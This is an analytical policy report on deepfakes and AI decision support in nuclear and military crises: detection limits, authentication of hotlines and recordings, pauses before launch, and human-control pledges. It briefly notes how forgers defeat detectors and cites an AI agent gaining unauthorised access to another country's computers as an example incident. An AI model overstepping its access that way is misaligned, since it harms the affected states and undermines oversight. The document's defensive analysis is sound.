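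American officers share the general concern. Tucker (2026) reports that view from a special operations leader in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. The leader's view is a forecast, and the exercise is too thinly documented to show how likely such a conflict is.

### Whether AI checking can keep up

Detectors are already fast enough for most crises, so their weakness is accuracy. Training on newer fakes helps considerably in some cases. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its score on videos from Google's Veo 3.1, which it had not been trained on, rose from 77 to 96. But its score on one set of LTX videos fell from 87 to 67, and retraining it on LTX videos instead lowered its average score.

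Developers can update their detectors continually, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* proposes. But a forger can run a fake through every public detector and release it only when they all miss it, and he needs to succeed only once. He can also degrade the picture, since the same paper cites evidence that simple changes in quality defeat most freely available detectors. Better laboratory scores may not help much either. According to *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026), recent analysis attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcuts that work in one test collection and fail elsewhere.

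AI can also help with slower checks, such as searching archives for an earlier copy of a picture or suggesting where it was taken. A person can then compare the two pictures without trusting the software. Checking text is harder. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CogWar Newsletter* (2026) summarises a study in which language models misjudged the attitude of about one in three Russian texts. The models were classifying opinions, not looking for fakes, but an analyst who used them to sort Russian posts during a crisis would get the same kind of errors.

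Even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag many real recordings. Suppose 1,000 clips arrive during a crisis and 100 are fake. A detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of real clips will flag 90 fakes and 90 real clips, so half of its warnings will be wrong. At their error rates, the students in the *DF26* study would have dismissed 216 real clips and caught about 53 fakes.

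The operator can make the detector require stronger evidence before it flags a clip. If it then flags only 1 per cent of real clips and catches 60 per cent of fakes, it wrongly flags nine real clips and misses 40 fakes. The better setting depends on the decision. A leader considering an attack should worry more about believing a fake, while an official deciding whether to send people to shelters should worry more about dismissing a true warning.

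The harm caused by doubting real evidence is difficult to measure. Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, argues that doubt sown after the chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013 stalled action. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, a nerve agent, nearly four weeks after the attack. By then the British parliament had voted against a military response, and Syria had agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Memories of the false intelligence about Iraq also made legislators cautious, so disinformation alone cannot explain the delay.

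## Measures that add time or make evidence checkable

If a government has too little time to check a report before deciding, it can make waiting safer or arrange in advance to get the result sooner. Many measures for doing this are older than AI.

### Forces and policies that let a leader wait

Nuclear-armed submarines make it safer to wait, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all have them. They are expensive. According to the Federation of American Scientists, operating and modernising the whole American nuclear force, including its submarines, will cost nearly $1 trillion over a decade.

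Submarines are safe only while they stay hidden. Lin warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an adversary might find them by combining AI with better sensors, and then be more tempted to strike first. Nobody has shown publicly that this is possible, but a government that relies on submarines would need to keep testing whether they can still hide.

A government can end launch on warning at little expense by changing its plans and training. Its leader would no longer have to decide whether to retaliate before the incoming warheads landed. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review kept the ability to launch during an attack but said the country did not rely on it. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards launch on warning.

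Critics object that a policy of not launching on warning would sacrifice missiles in silos and might encourage an enemy to attack them. An attacker would still face retaliation from submarines, so this objection is strongest for a state that has few or none. The promise is also impossible to verify, and a frightened leader could break it. The policy would still help within the state that adopted it, because staff who had never rehearsed a hurried launch would be less likely to propose one.

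### Pauses and second opinions

A government could require its leader to wait for a fixed period, or to obtain another official's agreement, before ordering an attack that cannot be undone. No nuclear-armed state has publicly committed its leader to a waiting period. In the United States, launch crews work in pairs, but the president can order a launch alone.

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would stop a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised it. Congress has never passed it. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a quicker check, in which the secretary of defense would certify that a launch order came from the president and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

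A second opinion helps most when it rests on different evidence. If two officials would each wrongly accept one false alarm in ten, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. But if both read the same machine summary, they may make the same mistakes, and the rate could stay near one in ten. The second official should therefore start from the original reports and give an opinion before hearing the first official's.

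Less demanding versions of the same rule could apply to conventional strikes. A commander could require staff to recheck any target whose intelligence record is more than a few months old. This requirement might have exposed the outdated record that reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab. It would also slow a campaign, and some mobile targets would escape.

### Whether an adversary could exploit a pause

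An enemy who knows that a leader must wait ten minutes could try to destroy as much as possible in that time. The pause is worth this risk only if the mistakes it prevents would be worse than the damage it allows.

Suppose again that the chance of a real attack is 0.6 and that acting on a false alarm costs 100. A check during the pause exposes 95 per cent of false alarms. Ignoring the small chance that it wrongly dismisses a real attack, the pause saves on average

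0.4 × 0.95 × 100 = 38

If D is the additional damage that a real attacker can do during the pause, pausing adds an average of 0.6 × D in damage. The pause is worthwhile as long as D is below about 63. For a state with submarines at sea, D might be 20, so the pause would add 12 and prevent 38. For a state that would lose most of its weapons, D might be 80, so the pause would add 48 and prevent the same 38. The objection is therefore sound for some states but weak for others, and survivable forces make the other safeguards practical by limiting the damage that a delay can add.

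A well-designed rule can also lower D. It would apply to launching attacks but not to protective steps, so bombers could take off, warships could shoot down incoming missiles and people could go to shelters while the leader waited. It could also end the pause early if two different kinds of sensor confirmed an incoming attack. The pause gives an enemy much less to exploit when the leader is considering a nuclear first strike and no attack is under way.

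An enemy could still jam the channels that staff need for the check, or cause false alarms until staff stopped taking the pause seriously. A fixed maximum length for the pause limits the harm from jamming, because the decision returns to the leader when the time runs out. Repeated false alarms are harder to counter, since staff must keep taking every one seriously.

### Software that shows doubt and alternatives

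Decision-support software could display the evidence against its own answer. For a reported attack, it might show how many independent sources the reports trace back to, the most plausible peaceful explanation, and how often its answer changed when the query was repeated. For a target, it might show when the intelligence was last checked. American intelligence agencies have had similar standards for human analysts since 2007, requiring them to state uncertainty explicitly and consider alternatives.

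Software can display its uncertainty using little computing power, but people need time to read it. The display also helps only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. Engineers can test this for common events. For example, if software assigns a 70 per cent probability to each of 1,000 objects being a truck, about 700 should be trucks. Engineers can't run the same test for nuclear attacks on a country with early-warning satellites, because no such attack has ever happened.

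Lin adds that people generally cannot follow how an advanced machine-learning system reaches a conclusion. The system can find statistical associations but cannot establish causes without other techniques. A fluent explanation may therefore make an answer more persuasive without making it more reliable. Showing the original reports is safer than showing the software's explanation, because a person can check the reports.

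The Federation of American Scientists lists a dedicated testing regime for AI in nuclear-related systems as a policy option. The regime would also measure how well people and software perform together. The Federation suggests starting with less risky uses, such as maintenance and the search for weaknesses in computer security. Lin's criteria for a low-risk use include time for human review and a way to isolate the system if it fails. Software that advises a president during an attack would probably fail the time criterion.

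### Signed recordings

Provenance is a checkable record of where a recording came from and how it has been edited. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a camera that follows the standard takes a picture, it calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file and signs the hash with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters even one pixel, the file no longer matches the signed hash. Editing programs that follow the standard add their own signed entries, so a viewer can see, for example, that a newspaper cropped the picture.

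Several camera makers and some phones support the standard, but most phones in war zones do not sign pictures, and many platforms remove the signed record when users upload a file. Signing is cheap once the equipment supports it. The main burdens are replacing equipment, managing the keys and protecting witnesses, since a record of who took a picture could endanger them.

A digital signature proves which key signed a file, but it doesn't prove that the scene was real. Someone could photograph a fake on a screen, and the camera would sign the photo. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture it had not taken.

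The following example uses invented rates to show how the value of a signature depends on how common signatures are. It assumes that a video is equally likely to be real or fake before anyone checks it, and that one fake in 1,000 has a valid signature.

| Share of real videos with a signature | Chance that a signed video is real | Chance that an unsigned video is real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 49% |
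| 90% | 99.9% | 9% |

When few people sign their videos, a missing signature is almost no evidence of a fake. It becomes good evidence once nearly everyone signs, but genuine unsigned videos from people with old phones then become easier to dismiss. A government could use this to discredit videos from victims of its own strikes.

Governments can digitally sign their own material sooner than the public can. If an army signs every official video of its commanders, an unsigned surrender speech should immediately raise suspicion. Signatures would not have stopped people from sharing the fake video of President Zelensky, but they would have given journalists a quick, objective way to check it.

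### How a hotline authenticates a caller

In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. Diplomats chose teleprinters rather than telephones because speech invited misunderstanding and hasty replies. An impostor also cannot use a faked face or voice over a text link.

The original link authenticated a message in three steps:

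1. Each government made tapes of random characters, and its embassy delivered copies by hand to the other capital.
2. The sending machine combined each character of the message with the next one on the tape. Operators never used a stretch of tape twice.
3. The receiving machine reversed the process with its own copy.

A message from anyone without the tape would have come out as gibberish, so a readable message was strong evidence that it came from the right machine. But an intruder who knew the exact wording of a message and controlled the cable could have changed some characters without the tape. Modern systems detect such changes by adding a tag calculated from the whole message and a secret key, which no longer matches if even one letter is changed.

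A similar method works for calls. The receiver's equipment sends a random number, the caller's equipment combines it with a secret key, and the receiver's equipment checks the result. An impostor with a perfect copy of the leader's voice would fail this check without the key.

Both methods authenticate equipment, not the person using it. Staff at each end have to confirm that the leader is there and approved the words, so a disloyal operator or a stolen key could defeat the system. The link can also break, so the 1963 agreement provided for a radio circuit as a backup to the cable. The system does not protect a leader who takes calls on a personal phone.

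A government can refuse to answer a hotline call or lie during one. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US secretary of defense. A hotline is most useful when one side gives the other a fact it can check. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the USS Liberty, an American ship under attack, and were not joining the war. Soviet forces could check this against the aircraft's course.

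Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought stronger crisis communications were among the least risky uses of technology in nuclear command. They mentioned CATALINK, a proposal for a simple, secure text system that several nuclear states could share.

### Call-back rules

Most officials have no hotline, but they can check a caller's identity by hanging up and calling back. They need to use a number from their own directory, because a caller can give a false number or fake the one on the display. Calling back takes a few minutes and perhaps causes some embarrassment. In 2008, it might have spared Pakistan a day of military alert.

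The rule fails if someone has taken over the real line or if nobody answers. According to Pakistani investigators, an Indian call-back in 2008 reached the impostor. Staff can reduce this risk by using two separate routes, such as a telephone call to the foreign ministry and a message through the embassy. If neither route produces an answer in time, the leader should treat the original message as unverified rather than false.

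### Independent sensors and shared pictures

In 1979, checking a missile warning against a second kind of sensor helped expose it as a false alarm. Building satellites and radars for such checks takes years and billions of dollars, and low-flying glide vehicles can delay radar confirmation.

Rivals could also check each other's warnings. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share data on missile launches. A Russian officer worried about a radar track could have asked an American colleague what the American satellites had detected. The centre never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and liability. An attacker could send false data through such a centre, but officers with their own sensors would use the shared data mainly to reject false alarms, and could ignore the data if it contradicted strong evidence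 of an attack.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over one another's territory. Every member could obtain copies of the pictures, which made them hard to dismiss as one government's fabrication. The flights required three days' notice, so they suited crises that developed slowly. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

Commercial satellites could now help check disputed claims faster. A group of governments could pay several companies to photograph disputed sites and release digitally signed copies to everyone at once. The armed forces concerned would object that fresh pictures help an enemy aim. Releasing only pictures of civilian sites, or less detailed pictures, would avoid much of that harm and could still show, for example, whether a port was burning.

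### Warning the public about an expected fake

Governments can sometimes warn people about a fake before it appears. On 3 February 2022 American officials said that Russia had planned to stage a video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for war. They refused to publish their evidence. Russia is not known to have used such a video when it invaded three weeks later. The warning may have deterred Russia from using one, or the intelligence may have been wrong.

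Warning the public about a likely deepfake takes little effort and can reach people before they form an opinion. Ukraine's warning in March 2022 probably made the deepfake of Zelensky surrendering less believable. But a government could also use a warning to discredit true evidence in advance, and repeated warnings may make people doubt everything. A specific warning, such as "expect a false surrender speech", does less harm than a general statement that videos cannot be trusted. It should include where to find the genuine announcement.

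### What the human-control pledges require

Governments have made several commitments to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. They differ in what they cover and in legal force.

| Text | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 16 November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | Statement of policy in an enacted law |
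| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | All command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons | Not binding |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Any "major military operation" | Spoken account by an American official |

The statement President Biden and President Xi Jinping made in Lima, Peru, covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning, intelligence or advice that may lead to that decision. A leader who ordered a launch because of a false AI-generated summary would not have violated it.

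The American and Franco-British pledges are broader. Lin quotes the 2022 American review as promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, and France and Britain use similar language. "Informing" could cover an analyst's work preparing the briefing. None of the pledges specifies how much time the human in the loop must have or what evidence they must see.

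Section 1638 is part of an enacted law, but its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) gives its title as "Sense of Congress", a phrase for opinions that create no legal duties. The section states that AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards and attaches no penalty. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) overstates the section's force by describing it as requiring human action. One part bears directly on deepfakes, stating that AI should not weaken the way forces validate messages from command authorities.

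The Institute for Law & AI reports that the defence act for fiscal 2026 creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI and requires a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses. These provisions could improve the testing of decision-support systems, but neither sets a minimum time for human judgement.

Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), comes closest to addressing decision time. Its preamble expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows" and distorted decision-making. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states on such matters. The resolution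 also put the subject on the agenda for the session that began in September 2026.

The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so it has the least support among the governments it addresses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of such use. In opposing a companion resolution on military AI, the American delegation warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian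 think tank ORF, considers rivalry and uneven commitments serious limits on the resolution.

Lin thinks binding international limits are unlikely because inspectors would struggle to verify them even with very intrusive access. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could change its software after they left. This is a good argument against relying on a rival's promise but a weaker one against making one's own, because a government benefits from avoiding an accidental launch whether or not its rival takes the same care.

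Talks on autonomous weapons have also produced no binding rules. A UN conference on the weapons ended on 21 November 2026. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) describes the outcome as a weakened pledge to hold further discussions on new rules within two years. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but with no firm promise to restrain the weapons. The talks concerned machines that attack with little or no human oversight, so a resulting treaty might not cover software that only advises a commander.

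### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump received Xi in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. Their statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "SI incidents", from Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where China's State Council uses "AI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

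The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify a message or what each side would disclose. The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That work may matter more for deepfakes, because a false order or a false report of an attack is primarily a military matter.

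In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists suggest incidents that might trigger a message through the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, mentions an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings mentions an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. None of these examples is a fake video, so the governments would have to decide whether a deepfake of a commander counts as an AI incident.

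Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold. A low threshold would bury important messages among trivial ones, while a high one would delay a warning until someone was sure. Either side might also hesitate to report a failure that revealed what its systems could do.

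Progress since September has been mostly verbal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the speech similarly. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the channel still had to be settled. Xi called there for AI to remain under human control, while Trump rejected "globalist" regulation.

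On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. The same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That commitment covers more than nuclear weapons, but he did not define "major" or "involved". According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese summary pledged greater cooperation on AI.

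Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the text sets no deadline or format. The dialogue could cover missile launch notifications or a three-way crisis line, but the leaders have not promised either.

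### A human with only seconds to decide

Requiring a person's approval prevents a software fault from launching an attack on its own, even if the person has only seconds to decide. But it gives little protection against a mistaken recommendation that looks correct, because a reviewer with 3.6 seconds per target has no time to investigate.

An accident in the 2003 Iraq war shows that time alone is not enough to prevent mistakes. On 23 March, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery, and the operators had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the operators did not have the fullest available picture of the airspace. They made the decision to fire, but most of what they knew about the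 aircraft came from the system that had misidentified it.

If software makes five serious errors in 100 recommendations, a reviewer who sees only its summary may catch none of them, while one who can call a pilot, open the original picture or consult another sensor might catch four. A human-control rule should therefore be judged by whether it guarantees the reviewer separate evidence, enough time to use it and the authority to reject a recommendation without punishment. The published pledges do not explicitly guarantee any of these.

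A rule that requires human approval may do harm if people lack the time to check what they approve. The approver could become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Commanders might also feel freer to use faster software because somebody had formally approved each result. The remedy is to slow recommendations to the rate at which people can check them, at least for decisions that could widen a war.

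### What India and Pakistan have and lack

India and Pakistan already have several measures that need little technology, including a hotline that their directors of military operations have had since 1971 and have often used weekly. On 10 May 2025 Pakistan's director called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop fighting that afternoon. Officers who talk regularly are more likely to notice an impostor's odd questions, but it is still sensible to call back to confirm who is speaking, because a voice can be cloned.

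The two governments also exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January, under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. A 2005 agreement requires each to notify the other at least three days before testing a ballistic missile. A genuine notice gives radar crews an innocent explanation for a launch.

These arrangements have gaps. The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and on 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired one, a supersonic BrahMos, which crashed in Pakistan without killing anyone. India publicly admitted the accident two days later, and Pakistani officials complained that it had not told them at once. The two armies had a direct line, but nobody used it. If a fake video of a second missile had appeared during those two days, the real crash would have made it believable, and Pakistan would have had no Indian explanation to check it against.

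Neither country would have much warning of a missile attack, so faster checking would give their leaders little extra time. Specialists have long believed that both countries store many warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, so waiting may be safer than the flight time suggests. Separate storage slows a mistaken launch, but each side may end it during a crisis. Both are also developing nuclear forces at sea, which make it harder to keep warheads and missiles apart.

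The easiest improvements would extend existing arrangements. India and Pakistan could add cruise missiles to the notification agreement and promise to report an accidental launch within minutes. They could give the army hotline a challenge code and a second route, and set up a link between the two leaders' offices that is used just as routinely. They could also agree not to act on a call or video from the other side until an officer on the hotline had confirmed or denied it. A denial could be false, but this rule would probably have ended the 2008 hoax with the first call.
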